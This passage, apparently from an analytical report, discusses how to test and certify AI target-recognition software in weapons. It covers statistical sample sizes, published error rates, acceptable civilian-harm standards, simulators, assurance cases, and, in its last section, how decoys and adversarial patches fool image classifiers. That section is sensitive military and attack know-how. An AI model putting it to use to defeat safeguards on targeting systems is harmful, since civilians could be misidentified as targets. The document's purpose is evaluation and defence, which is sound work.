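With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to 3,000 / 15.5, or about 194, independent trials. If the software made no errors, the developer could claim an error rate below about 1.5 per cent, whereas counting every frame as a trial would give 0.1 per cent. Saving more frames from each pass would barely help, because 100 passes at this correlation equal at most 200 independent trials. To support the 0.1 per cent claim, the testers would need 1,548 passes.

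The correlation is hard to estimate. If the software makes no errors, testers can't tell from the results whether errors cluster. They then have to use a figure from similar software or assume the worst case, a correlation of 1, in which each pass counts as one trial. Even that may overcount the independent trials if all 100 passes used the same vehicle on the same afternoon.

The number of frames in a dataset can be a misleading measure of how much evidence it contains. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) surveys thermal recordings of drones. One dataset has 36,600 frames from 8 sequences, while another has about 40,650 frames from 1,760 sequences. A third contains repeated frames, which add no evidence. They occur because thermal cameras often capture frames more slowly than the video format stores them.

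Errors also cluster by recording. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general image model, without extra training, on 289 pictures of military vehicles cut from three videos from Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third. They link the differences to video quality. For predicting performance on a new video, the effective sample size is closer to 3 than to 289. A tester with only the first and third videos would have expected more than 80 per cent on the next one.

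The same problem can affect the split between training and test data. Radar pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies in both sets. The software can then score well by memorising training pictures. Keeping each recording entirely in one set avoids this, and Lenhard and colleagues did so for their test frames.

### What published tests have found

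Armed forces rarely publish error rates. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that a US Army research centre has tried its target recognition software with an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona, but gives no figures. Defense Daily's *Media Gaggle With Sgt. Maj. Kellen Rowley*, which also gives no figures, reports that a senior enlisted adviser told reporters in July 2026 that the recognition software on the Bumblebee V2, a drone that hunts other drones, was heading in the right direction but still needed work.

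The public figures come mostly from research laboratories. Fielded systems may do better, because their developers can train them on secret images of the vehicles they need to recognise. The figures also depend on which task was tested. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition in radar images, treats detection and classification as separate stages. Classification is usually scored on images already cropped around a vehicle, so the score leaves out everything the detector missed.

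The highest scores come from MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used since the late 1990s. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network that identified the vehicle correctly 99.1 per cent of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the whole vehicle, and retrained the network on the thin frame of ground that remained. It was still right 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground around each vehicle is similar in the training and test images, so a network can learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle. Researchers had warned about this as early as 2004, but MSTAR remained the main benchmark.

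Shaya ran a harder test on a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types. After training on two simple scenes, the network scored 96.8 per cent on new pictures from those scenes and 22.8 per cent on pictures from three cluttered ones. Hiding the background raised the score on the cluttered scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8 per cent. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the dataset, had already reported finding no good method for handling changes of scene and angle.

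The viewing angle mattered about as much. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. When only a few vehicle types lacked training images at the test angle, accuracy on those few was 9 per cent at the 45-degree gap, compared with 22.4 per cent when every type lacked them. The network mostly misidentified those few types as ones that had training images from that angle. A weapon whose target library has good images of enemy vehicles but poor ones of local farm machinery might similarly mistake the machinery for enemy vehicles.

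Results from cameras are lower, partly because many of the tests are harder. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 videos made at military sites in France and Norway, with snow, rain and partly hidden vehicles. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a car. The best reached an average precision of 29.3 per cent. This measure averages precision over different levels of recall, and here it counts a detection as correct if the software's box overlaps enough with the true one. On a version of the measure that also requires tighter overlap, no model reached 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air.

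None of these detectors were trained on the military footage, so the study measures how well they perform without suitable training data. Some of the errors were harmless, such as a box that fitted the tank but left out its gun barrel. Differences between the air and ground results may partly reflect location, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway.

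In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on military images. Their dataset has 1,700 drone pictures with seven classes, including tanks, artillery and soldiers. Precision ranged from 62 to 75 per cent and recall from 56 to 67 per cent, depending on the type of image. The thermal and night-vision images were ordinary photographs with altered colours, so the results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform with a real thermal camera, which would pick up heat from an engine that a recoloured photograph cannot show.

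Lenhard and colleagues tested detectors for airborne drones on real thermal footage. Even the best detector missed more than 40 per cent of the drones. Misses were more common when the drone was tiny, flew in front of buildings, or was about as warm as its background. The choice of training data affected the results more than the size or generation of the model. A detector may miss a drone in some frames and still find it in others, but not if the drone stays in front of the same warm wall.

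These studies give a certifying authority good reason to distrust any figure measured on the scenes where the software was trained. None of them tested a weapon, so they do not show how well a particular one works.

### Why some errors matter more than others

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) trained a classifier on simulated radar images and tested it on real ones. The classifier was right about 88 per cent of the time, and many of its errors came from confusing the T-62 and the T-72, two similar Soviet tanks. That confusion would hardly matter to a commander who means to attack enemy tanks, and treating the two as one class raised the score to 92 per cent.

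Mistaking an ambulance for a tank is a serious error, but it may barely affect a model's accuracy score. Suppose a test set of 10,000 objects includes 20 ambulances, and the software classifies half of them as armoured vehicles. These ten errors lower its accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, so a model that is 99 per cent accurate could still misidentify half the ambulances. Defense One (2024) argues that the large general-purpose models some forces use to compile target lists suit tasks in which a false positive does little harm, such as finding customers for a product, whereas in targeting it could kill an innocent person.

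False negatives also vary in seriousness. Missing an incoming missile is usually worse than missing a tank, so it could make sense to give an air-defence gun a lower threshold than a loitering munition, provided few civilian aircraft fly nearby.

A test set that matches the battlefield will contain few ambulances, so it will provide little evidence of how often the software misclassifies them. For rare events, the Department of Defense guidebook warns that representative data is not enough and "may be counterproductive". Testers can include many more ambulances than a patrol would meet and measure the error rate for each type of object separately. They can then calculate precision from those rates and the mix of objects expected in the field. The test report should include the full confusion matrix and the number of trials for each type, because zero errors on only four ambulances is weak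 evidence of a low error rate.

### What error rate would be acceptable

Liezenga and colleagues write that what counts as "reasonable performance" in military use is an open question and depends heavily on context. There are at least four ways to answer it.

Many people would first require that the weapon make no more mistakes than a trained person. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they need not fire out of fear. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critics who reject these weapons because they are not human. If that objection fails, it seems natural to compare the weapon's results with a soldier's. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also objects to the standard critics apply to autonomous weapons, and argues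 that they misunderstand what the rule of distinction requires.

The guidebook's practical objection is that "human baselines are ill-defined" and that people vary especially widely on the kinds of task that developers give to AI. A requirement to detect targets as well as humans do does not specify whether the human is the best gunner or an average one, rested or awake for 20 hours. Testers could settle this by choosing a group, such as gunners who qualified in the past year, and showing them the same scenes under the same time limit. But this would be expensive. If gunners and software both make errors in 1 per cent of scenes, each would have to be tested on about 4,900 independent scenes to give an 80 per cent chance of showing that the software's error rate is less than half a percentage point higher.

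Software with the same average error rate as human gunners can still fail differently, because weaknesses vary from gunner to gunner but are the same in every copy of the software. If the software mistakes a common type of minibus for an armoured vehicle, every turret running it will make that mistake until someone notices.

An absolute ceiling, such as 1 false acceptance in 1,000, avoids the argument about gunners. Engineers tend to prefer such ceilings because they can test them. Blasch and colleagues describe quantitative bounds on performance, such as precision at different distances, as one approach to certifying AI. The weakness is that the chosen number still needs a basis. A ceiling per object also permits far more harm on a crowded road than in a desert, so it makes sense only together with limits on where forces use the weapon.

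A standard based on expected civilian harm takes into account how many civilian vehicles the system encounters. Suppose the turret wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as targets, the gunner stops nine out of ten of these errors, and each vehicle carries two people. The turret would fire on about 20 civilians in 100 patrols if each patrol met 980 civilian vehicles, but on only one civilian in about 500 patrols if each met 10. This standard suits people who see AI as a way to reduce civilian casualties. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) contrasts that view with the argument that technology is no substitute for professional judgment. The standard also reflects precautions outside the software. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) examines how checks at separate stages, from legal qualification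 to locating the target, can reduce the risk of false positives.

But the estimate depends on guesses about traffic and gunners that an optimistic planner could adjust. It also allows a force to offset harm in one place against benefits in another. Few people would accept a weapon that reliably attacked one type of ambulance, even though its expected toll could be lower than that of the artillery it replaced.

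The remaining option is to set separate, stricter ceilings for protected objects such as ambulances and aid convoys. The best argument for this comes from a Just Security article on protected emblems, which reports that red crosses, UN markings and similar signs seem to be missing from the training data of military models, or that the models treat them as background, and that testing therefore does not check whether software recognises them. Aid workers often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, so they can also resemble the military patterns the software looks for.

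Combining these standards would probably be best. An authority could use expected harm to decide where the weapon may operate and how low the general ceiling should be. It could then set separate ceilings for protected objects and refuse to relax them for any military benefit. A comparison with gunners would help check whether the ceilings are realistic.

The error ceilings for protected objects would be the hardest to demonstrate. Showing that the turret accepts fewer than 1 in 10,000 ambulances as targets would take almost 30,000 independent encounters without an error, more than any test range could stage. With 299 error-free encounters, testers could claim only that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The authority would then have to keep the turret away from roads that ambulances use, or find evidence other than field trials.

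## Test data, simulation, field trials and the assurance case

Evidence about how the turret treats ambulances can come from stored images, simulators, mathematical proofs and field trials. Each of the first three is weaker than a field trial in some way, so the programme has to explain how it combines the evidence. The order of work also matters, because an early mistake, such as a mislabelled test set, distorts the results that depend on it.

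### Putting the operating envelope into practice

The programme should settle the operating envelope first, because it determines which images the developers need to collect. The turret's invented certificate allows use at 300 to 2,000 metres, in open country, without heavy rain or smoke. Each of these limits needs a definition that a crew can apply. A gunner cannot measure rainfall, so a limit of 8 millimetres an hour would be less practical than forbidding use whenever the gunner cannot make out a building 1,000 metres away through the thermal camera. "Open country" is harder to define. Farmland often has a village in view, so the certificate would have to state how close the village may be.

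Soldiers also find new uses for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb meant for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles, but a person still picks out the vehicle. If a unit took the turret into a town because it had worked well in the fields, the classifier would be classifying scenes that nobody had tested. Planners should therefore ask soldiers early how they would be tempted to use the weapon, then either test those uses or forbid them.

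### What each stage of testing adds

Testers usually start by testing the model by itself on stored images because this is cheap. Later stages cost more and allow fewer trials, but they can reveal faults that earlier stages cannot.

| What the testers run | A fault that could first appear here |
|---|---|
| The model, on images it has never seen | It mistakes snow-covered lorries for armoured vehicles |
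| The model in a simulator | It confuses two vehicles after they cross behind smoke |
| The complete turret on a range | Vibration from the engine blurs the picture |
| The turret with its crew in an exercise | Gunners leave the camera zoomed out, so distant vehicles are only a few pixels wide |

American programmes group these stages by who runs them: first the contractor, then the government's developmental testers, then its operational testers. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the US Air Force, developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specifications, while operational testing checks whether ordinary users can accomplish a mission with it in conditions close to combat. The Air Force traditionally treated the two as separate phases, and an aircraft that failed the second went back to the first.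 This suits an aircraft whose design is nearly final, but a learned model may need retraining after every surprise in the field, and each retraining can invalidate earlier test results. The study found that the Air Force did not yet have a standard, repeatable process for testing AI.

Splitting the work between organisations can also lose evidence. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* describes a detector that finds people and vehicles in drone video. Besides calculating an overall score, its developers mapped where in the picture the errors occurred and found that most were near the edges. On the turret, such a fault would affect detection of vehicles just as they came into view. The paper notes that such evidence usually belongs to the company and never reaches government testers. It recommends that developers share summaries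 such as the error map, which a buyer could require in the contract.

### Where the images come from

Enemy vehicles are hard to photograph because the enemy hides them. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook warns that adversaries conceal data about their equipment and tactics and deliberately mislead observers. Developers may have to rely on parade photographs, captured vehicles and similar models owned by allies. Parade photographs show tanks clean and fully visible, but a tank at the front may be under branches and netting, with a metal cage welded to its roof. The armed forces may have better images but be unable to share them with developers for security reasons.

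Developers can easily neglect images of civilian vehicles because they are easier to collect than images of military ones. The Department of Defense's earlier guidebook on AI describes a problem called giraffing, in which a model reports giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training set had too many giraffes and too few pictures without them. A turret trained almost entirely on pictures containing tanks could similarly report tanks in empty fields. Its developers need plenty of pictures of empty scenes, as well as pictures of the lorries, tractors and ambulances used where the turret will operate. If that is eastern Europe, pictures from Arizona would be a poor substitute.

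People then have to label the images, which is slow and requires expertise when a vehicle is small or half hidden. Label errors limit what a test can show. If 1 in 200 of the objects labelled "civilian" in a test set are really military, a perfect classifier would accept them as targets, and the testers would record a false-acceptance rate of 0.5 per cent, five times the limit in the turret's certificate. Errors can also favour the developer. If labellers start from the model's own suggestions and correct only the obvious mistakes, the test will count some of the model's errors as right answers.

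Having two people label each image separately catches careless mistakes, but both may misidentify the same blurred shape. On a test range, testers know what each vehicle is because they put it there, so range footage is especially valuable for checking rare and serious errors.

### Keeping the test set independent

Developers commonly divide their data into three parts. They train the model on one, use another to compare versions and adjust settings, and keep the rest for a final test. They call the second part the "validation set", although using it does not validate the weapon in the engineering sense. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook says that developers typically set aside 10 to 30 per cent of the data for testing, and recommends that testers help decide how to divide it. Part of the test data can go to an outside organisation that the developers cannot influence.

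Keeping each recording in one part of the data prevents near-identical pictures from appearing in both training and testing. But repeated use can also make a test set less independent. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 500 civilian vehicles, and each version has a true error rate of 2 per cent. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically make only four or five errors, an apparent rate of about 0.9 per cent. A developer who reported that result would be reporting less than half the true rate, even though no test image had entered the training data.

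An independent tester can prevent developers from tuning their models to the test images by keeping the images on its own computers and limiting how often a developer may submit a model. Even a score alone gives the developer some information about the images, so the tester should eventually replace the set. Replacing it is expensive when it contains rare footage of enemy vehicles, and programmes will be tempted to keep using the old one.

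Synthetic images can fill gaps, for instance by showing a captured vehicle in snow when the only photographs were taken in summer. The AI guidebook mainly warns that a learned model relies on statistical patterns in its images, and usually nobody knows beforehand which patterns will matter. If every synthetic tank is slightly sharper than its background, the model may learn to identify tanks by their sharp edges. The guidebook suggests comparing the statistical properties of the real and synthetic images, then checking whether the model relies on the same features in both.

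Synthetic images are safer for training than for testing. If a model learns to rely on a flaw in synthetic training images, such as artificial sharpness, a test on real images can reveal the error. If the test images are also synthetic and share that flaw, the model may get an excellent score and the test won't reveal the error. A report should therefore always give the results on real images separately.

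### How testers check a simulator

A simulator can run thousands of encounters overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. Before relying on it, testers must show that its results match reality closely enough to answer a particular question. They might start by checking individual parts, such as how warm a simulated engine appears through the thermal camera compared with a real one. They should then compare whole simulated encounters with field trials that the simulator's builders did not use to adjust it.

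Suppose testers drive 200 vehicles past the real turret, then recreate the same 200 passes in the simulator, and the turret wrongly nominates 10 vehicles in each test. The error rates match, but the testers should also check whether the same vehicles caused the errors. If only one vehicle appears on both lists, the simulator has matched the error rate without reproducing the causes, because two unrelated lists of 10 would share at least one vehicle about 41 per cent of the time. The simulator's error rate could then be far off for a different mix of vehicles.

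A simulator that was good enough for testing older software may give misleading results for a learned model. An older fire-control program might calculate where to aim from a target's range, speed and direction. If the simulator gets those numbers right, the program behaves much as it would in the field, even if the simulated tank looks unrealistic. A learned classifier uses the whole image, so differences in grain, grass texture or video compression that a person would not notice could affect its output. The AI guidebook adds that timing errors can matter, and that testers risk missing important failures unless they run the weapon's actual software on its intended processors.

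An engineer can read the older program to see which inputs it uses, and so tell whether an update requires a more detailed simulator. Retraining makes this harder to judge, because a retrained classifier may start to rely on a feature that the previous version ignored and that the simulator renders poorly. Testers should therefore repeat at least some of the paired field and simulator trials for each new version.

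Simulators are better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. If the turret nominates a simulated ambulance as a target at dusk, testers can try to reproduce the error on the range, where a few passes may settle whether it is real. A million simulated passes without an error prove much less, because the simulator may lack the feature that would cause one. The AI guidebook says that field data usually cover only a small part of the conditions of interest. Methods for validating simulators with limited field data do not work in conditions where there are no field data and the system may behave erratically.

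### When the images change

A model can also fail because the images it receives differ from those used to train and test it, a difference called distribution shift. According to the National Academies study, models in service are certain to encounter conditions missing from their training data.

In 2021, the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that had done well in perfect conditions but failed badly after a subtle change, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that the program had learned to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle, and that the Air Force then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time. Military Times quotes Major General Daniel Simpson's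 description of the program as "confidently wrong" and reports that its own confidence rating was 90 per cent.

The misplaced confidence is more worrying than the drop in accuracy. If the software had reported low confidence, an operator could have ignored its output, or the software could have withheld it. A rule that limits the target list to objects scoring at least 0.9 might have removed few of these errors. A test programme therefore needs to check calibration under changed conditions as well as familiar ones.

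The episode also shows why testers should plan their comparisons. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so testers cannot tell from this result which change caused the problem. Four tests, with one missile and with several missiles from each angle, would have separated the effects. If the angle was the cause, the developers could collect images from above, but those images might not help if the cause was the number of missiles.

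### Choosing which conditions to test

Two conditions with two settings each require only four tests, but a weapon faces many more conditions. The autonomy guidebook lists weather, terrain, background traffic, friendly forces and enemy actions, and estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Even ten conditions with three settings each, such as clear, hazy or rainy weather, produce 59,049 combinations.

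Testers can cover many of these interactions with far fewer scenes than every combination would require, by making sure that each pair of settings occurs at least once, such as rain with dusk or dusk with a distant target. Ten conditions with three settings each have 405 such pairs. Each scene contains 45 of them, so about 15 well-chosen scenes can cover them all. These scenes catch a fault that appears whenever rain and dusk coincide. They can miss one that also requires a distant target, because any three conditions have 27 combinations and 15 scenes can include at most 15 of them.

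Testers still need many more ambulance scenes than ambulances' share of the traffic would supply. The autonomy guidebook also recommends testing in sequence, using early results to choose later tests. If the turret is slow to classify a white van at 1,500 metres, testers can try other white vehicles, other distances and a lower sun until they find the conditions in which it fails.

A search like this gives a poor estimate of how often the turret fails in service, because the testers are deliberately looking for failures. A developer could also make the rate look too low by adding easy scenes. The programme should therefore keep the search separate from a second set of trials, in which the testers draw the conditions at random from the envelope. The error rate in the certificate should come only from the random trials, unless statisticians correct for how the testers chose the other trials.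 If the search has led the developers to change the model, the testers must run the random trials after the change.

### What mathematics can prove

Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined range. They are appealing for a weapon that testers cannot try in every condition, and they can work well for ordinary software. Engineers could prove, for example, that the turret's control program never sends a firing command without a signal from the gunner's switch. They would still have to assume that the switch and the wiring work.

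Engineers can also prove some things about a learned model. Suppose a simplified model uses the brightness of two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and rejects an object as a target if the score $3a - 2b - 0.2$ is above zero. Changes in the light might move $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the model rejects the object for every combination in those ranges. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many combinations.

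A real network repeats this kind of calculation through many layers. The estimated range of scores tends to widen at each layer, and it can become so wide that the proof fails even though the network behaves correctly. More exact methods can require a lot of computation. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons in 2018. Later tools can handle considerably larger image networks, though their proofs usually concern small changes to particular images. A proof may also not hold for the network as it runs in the weapon, because most formal methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas a small computer in a turret may round its numbers heavily, and the rounding errors can accumulate.

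The more basic difficulty is that nobody can define an ambulance in terms of pixels. Proving that the turret rejects ambulances would require an exact description of every image that counts as one. A proof might cover a narrower claim, such as that the turret rejects one photograph of an ambulance at any brightness within a narrow range. Formal methods can currently guarantee a good deal about the software around the classifier and something about how stable its answers are, but not that it correctly identifies what is in front of the camera.

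### An assurance case for ambulances

By this point the programme has test scores, simulator results, field trials and perhaps a few proofs. An assurance case is the argument that this evidence justifies a particular claim. The autonomy guidebook recommends breaking the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly, and recording "defeaters", doubts that would undermine the argument if true. Here is a short case for the turret, with invented evidence.

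| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this envelope, the turret nominates fewer than 1 in 100 of the ambulances that come into view, at 95 per cent confidence |
| Argument | The trials resembled the turret's intended use, the turret made few enough errors in them, and the fielded turret is the same as the one tested |
| Evidence | In 300 field passes by 20 ambulances, in conditions drawn at random from the envelope, the turret nominated none; software and camera records match the certificate |
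| Assumptions | The ambulances in the area resemble those tested, and crews switch off the ranking outside the envelope |

The most serious doubt about the case is whether its 300 passes are independent. If they are, they are enough for the claim, which requires 299 without an error. But if the turret's errors depend mainly on the vehicle, for instance because it mistakes one make of off-road ambulance for a military carrier, then driving the same 20 ambulances past it 15 times each adds little evidence. Twenty vehicles without an error would show only that the turret would misidentify fewer than about 14 per cent of the ambulances in service.

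The programme could borrow more ambulances, including makes used by local hospitals and aid agencies. It could also test the model on several hundred held-back photographs of other ambulances, which is weaker evidence than a live pass but covers more vehicles. If neither is possible, the programme should narrow the claim to the makes it tested. Commanders would then have to find out which makes operate in the area before using the turret.

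A turret that detected nothing would also satisfy the claim, so the case needs a companion claim that the turret finds real targets in the same conditions, with the same software settings. A reviewer might also ask whether the ambulances were clean and alone on the track. Ambulances near the front may be muddy, travel in military convoys or have their red crosses covered, and the testers could repeat some passes under those conditions. If the turret then nominated an ambulance, the claim as written might fail, and the programme would have to retrain the model or exclude those conditions from the envelope.

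Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that claims and evidence can give an appearance of assurance when nobody has examined the argument connecting them. They reviewed 240 testing practices and studied AI agents that help run military operations, not target classifiers, but the warning applies here too. Most of the doubts above concern whether evidence such as "we drove ambulances past the turret 300 times" supports a claim such as "the turret is safe around ambulances".

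An assurance case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official inquiry found that those preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the key dangers. A developer who wants to sell a turret also has a reason to assume it is safe. Someone independent should therefore write the list of doubts, and the approving official should see which ones remain unanswered.

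### AMLAS

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a six-stage method from the University of York for building an assurance case for a learned component. The developers first describe the component's role and the safety requirements that follow from it, then turn these into requirements for the model, such as a maximum rate at which it may nominate ambulances as targets. They next justify the data, the training and the tests, and finally show that the model still meets its requirements once installed in the wider system.

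Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. In the data stage, for example, the turret's developers would have to explain why 20 ambulances were enough, which might have exposed the problem before anyone booked a test range. But AMLAS starts from the wider system's safety requirements, so it cannot be used to decide whether 1 in 100 is acceptable. It also covers only the learned component, so the gunner's behaviour and the control program need separate arguments.

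The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends AMLAS and points readers to a software tool for it, but doesn't name a weapon programme that has used it. The recommendation still gives an American programme manager an official reason to ask a contractor for an AMLAS assurance case. The guidebook warns that assurance cases take a lot of time, become hard to manage for complex systems, and make confidence in the whole case difficult to calculate. In the ambulance example, for instance, the field result has a confidence level of 95 per cent, but nobody can attach a comparable number to the assumption that crews will switch off the ranking when they enter a village.

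### Certifying one task at a time

The same guidebook describes task-based certification, which approves a system for particular tasks instead of checking it against a long list of requirements. It compares this with training people, who earn qualifications step by step. A programme might first certify the turret to propose tracked vehicles as targets by day in an area without civilians. It could approve night use after more trials, and use near villages later still or not at all. It would withhold certification for any task where it lacked enough evidence.

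This approach gets a useful weapon to soldiers sooner and lets testers concentrate on a few conditions at a time. It also makes refusal easier, because an official can reject one task without rejecting the weapon. But according to the guidebook, realistic scenarios are expensive, judging complex tasks can be subjective, and the approach assumes the system will improve over time.

A classifier needs far more test evidence for each task than a person does. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and assumes that someone who stops for pedestrians on one street will stop for them on the next, which is reasonable because people generalise in familiar ways. A classifier that recognises ambulances at noon may not recognise them at dusk. Tasks can also interfere with each other, so a turret that ranks stationary vehicles well and tracks moving ones well might still put targets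 in the wrong order when it has to do both.

The guidebook covers autonomous systems but excludes the automation of tasks in human-operated ones. It clearly applies to the loitering munition's backup mode but may not apply to a turret whose gunner approves every shot, even though the same classifier could make the same mistakes in both.

### Whether narrow testing is enough

Some critics doubt that any such scheme can provide enough evidence. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that militaries are adopting AI faster than they can test it. It points out that formal methods are hard to apply to these systems, that trials and simulations give only partial information, and that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. The briefing covers decision-support software, not autonomous weapons, but the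 same limits apply to the classifiers in both. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that complete testing before fielding is often impossible and that many of the worst failures are very rare.

The guidebook recommends further testing and monitoring after a system enters service. Human Rights Watch objects to using the battlefield to establish how a system behaves, because real people are harmed while the military learns. This objection is hard to answer if the programme skipped a trial it could have run, but weaker if it has tested one use thoroughly and monitors that use for unexpected behaviour.

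*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023) also describes the range of possible test scenarios as "immense, if not infinite". It proposes fielding such weapons gradually, certifying a few capabilities first while testing continues on the rest. Richard and colleagues similarly find that current methods cannot support broad claims about a whole AI agent system but could support narrower ones if the methods mature. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official says people can check the results of a narrow use because they still have a fairly good idea of what those results should look like.

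This reply is convincing for some weapons. An air-defence gun on a ship far from air routes meets few kinds of object, and testers can try most of them. The reply is also plausible for the turret in a depopulated border zone. Near a village, there are so many possible vehicles, loads, markings and viewing angles that an envelope defined as narrow would be wide in practice. Even in the border zone, testing can support a claim about how often the turret errs, but it can't guarantee that the turret will never mistake a particular vehicle.

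A narrow certificate also depends on people using the weapon only in the conditions the certificate covers. A commander under attack may move the turret to the edge of a village because it is the only gun available. The trials in open country would then be weak evidence of how the system will prioritise the vehicles there.

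## Decoys, spoofing and jamming

An enemy can expose a weapon to conditions it was never tested in, even if the weapon stays in familiar terrain. A turret's trials in open country, for example, may never have included an inflatable tank. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence software, argues that testing a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves against an active adversary, and that a certification argument built on such tests "stops holding the moment conditions turn contested". This is slightly too strong, because a classifier that confuses tanks with tractors in normal conditions is unlikely to do better when someone is trying to fool it. But a good result in normal conditions is very weak evidence that the classifier can withstand deception.

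### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose the turret mistakes four types of decoy for real tanks 2 per cent of the time, and a fifth type 60 per cent of the time. If the fifth type makes up 1 in 100 of the decoys in a test, the average error rate is about 2.6 per cent. An enemy who discovers which type works best will stop making the other four, and the error rate in the field will rise to 60 per cent even though the software hasn't changed.

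More trials with the same mix of decoys would not help, because the enemy can change the mix after seeing what works. The relevant figure is the system's worst result against any deception the enemy has the resources to use.

A certificate should name each type of decoy, false signal and jamming that testers tried and give a separate result for each, because a general claim such as "resistant to decoys" means little. Commanders should treat any type not listed as untested.

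### How a decoy exploits the ranking

A decoy can be fairly crude, because it only has to outscore the real target. Suppose the munition that ranks armoured vehicles for an operator scores each object by multiplying the probability that it is a tank by a value of 10. A real tank under netting gets a probability of 0.80 and a score of 8, so a dummy in an open field needs a probability of only 0.81 to rank first. The dummy may well reach that, because its owners want it to be found, while the real crew is hiding. It may even look more like the clean, fully visible tanks in the training images than the real tank does.

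The enemy can also improve its odds by using more dummies. If each dummy independently has a 30 per cent chance of outscoring the real tank, four dummies give a 76 per cent chance that at least one will.

Deception can waste munitions on dummies, but it can also put a civilian object at the top of the target list. The enemy might add something to a civilian lorry that raises its probability score. Hiding the real target can have the same effect, because the next object on the list moves up. If better camouflage netting lowers a tank's score to 0.4, an unaltered tractor that scores 0.5 will rank first. A minimum score of 0.9 for entering the list would exclude the tractor, but not an altered lorry that scores 0.95.

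Testers can measure this with the per-scene tests described earlier by putting the real vehicle, the decoy and some civilian vehicles in the same scene, then running it again with the real vehicle hidden.

### Physical deception of image recognition

Different decoys fool different sensors. A painted inflatable may fool a camera but look cold to a thermal sensor. Radar responds to how an object reflects radio waves, whatever its colour. Decoys are an old tactic, and many also fool people.

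A newer weakness of learned models is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that an attacker computes to change a model's output, though a person may see only an odd sticker. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said that a patch might make software overlook an object or mistake a tank for a school bus. An operator who looked at the image would probably still see a tank. Patches are therefore most dangerous when nobody checks the image, whereas a good dummy can deceive both the software and the operator.

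In the best-known physical experiment, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018), black and white stickers on a stop sign made a classifier misread it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of frames filmed from a moving car. The classifier had been right on 91 per cent of ordinary test images. But the researchers had full access to the classifier, which an enemy might not have.

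*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a trial closer to a munition's view. The researchers printed patches on coated paper and placed them on the roof of a vehicle or around it. They then filmed from a height of about 40 metres, and from a drone at about 60 metres, in sun and shade, with the vehicle parked and moving. They measured the detector's objectness score, which is its confidence that an object is present. A tester would also need to check whether the patch lowers this score below the weapon's threshold, because a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 changes nothing if the weapon accepts every object above 0.5. The patches may also be less effective from 600 metres, where the pattern could blur.

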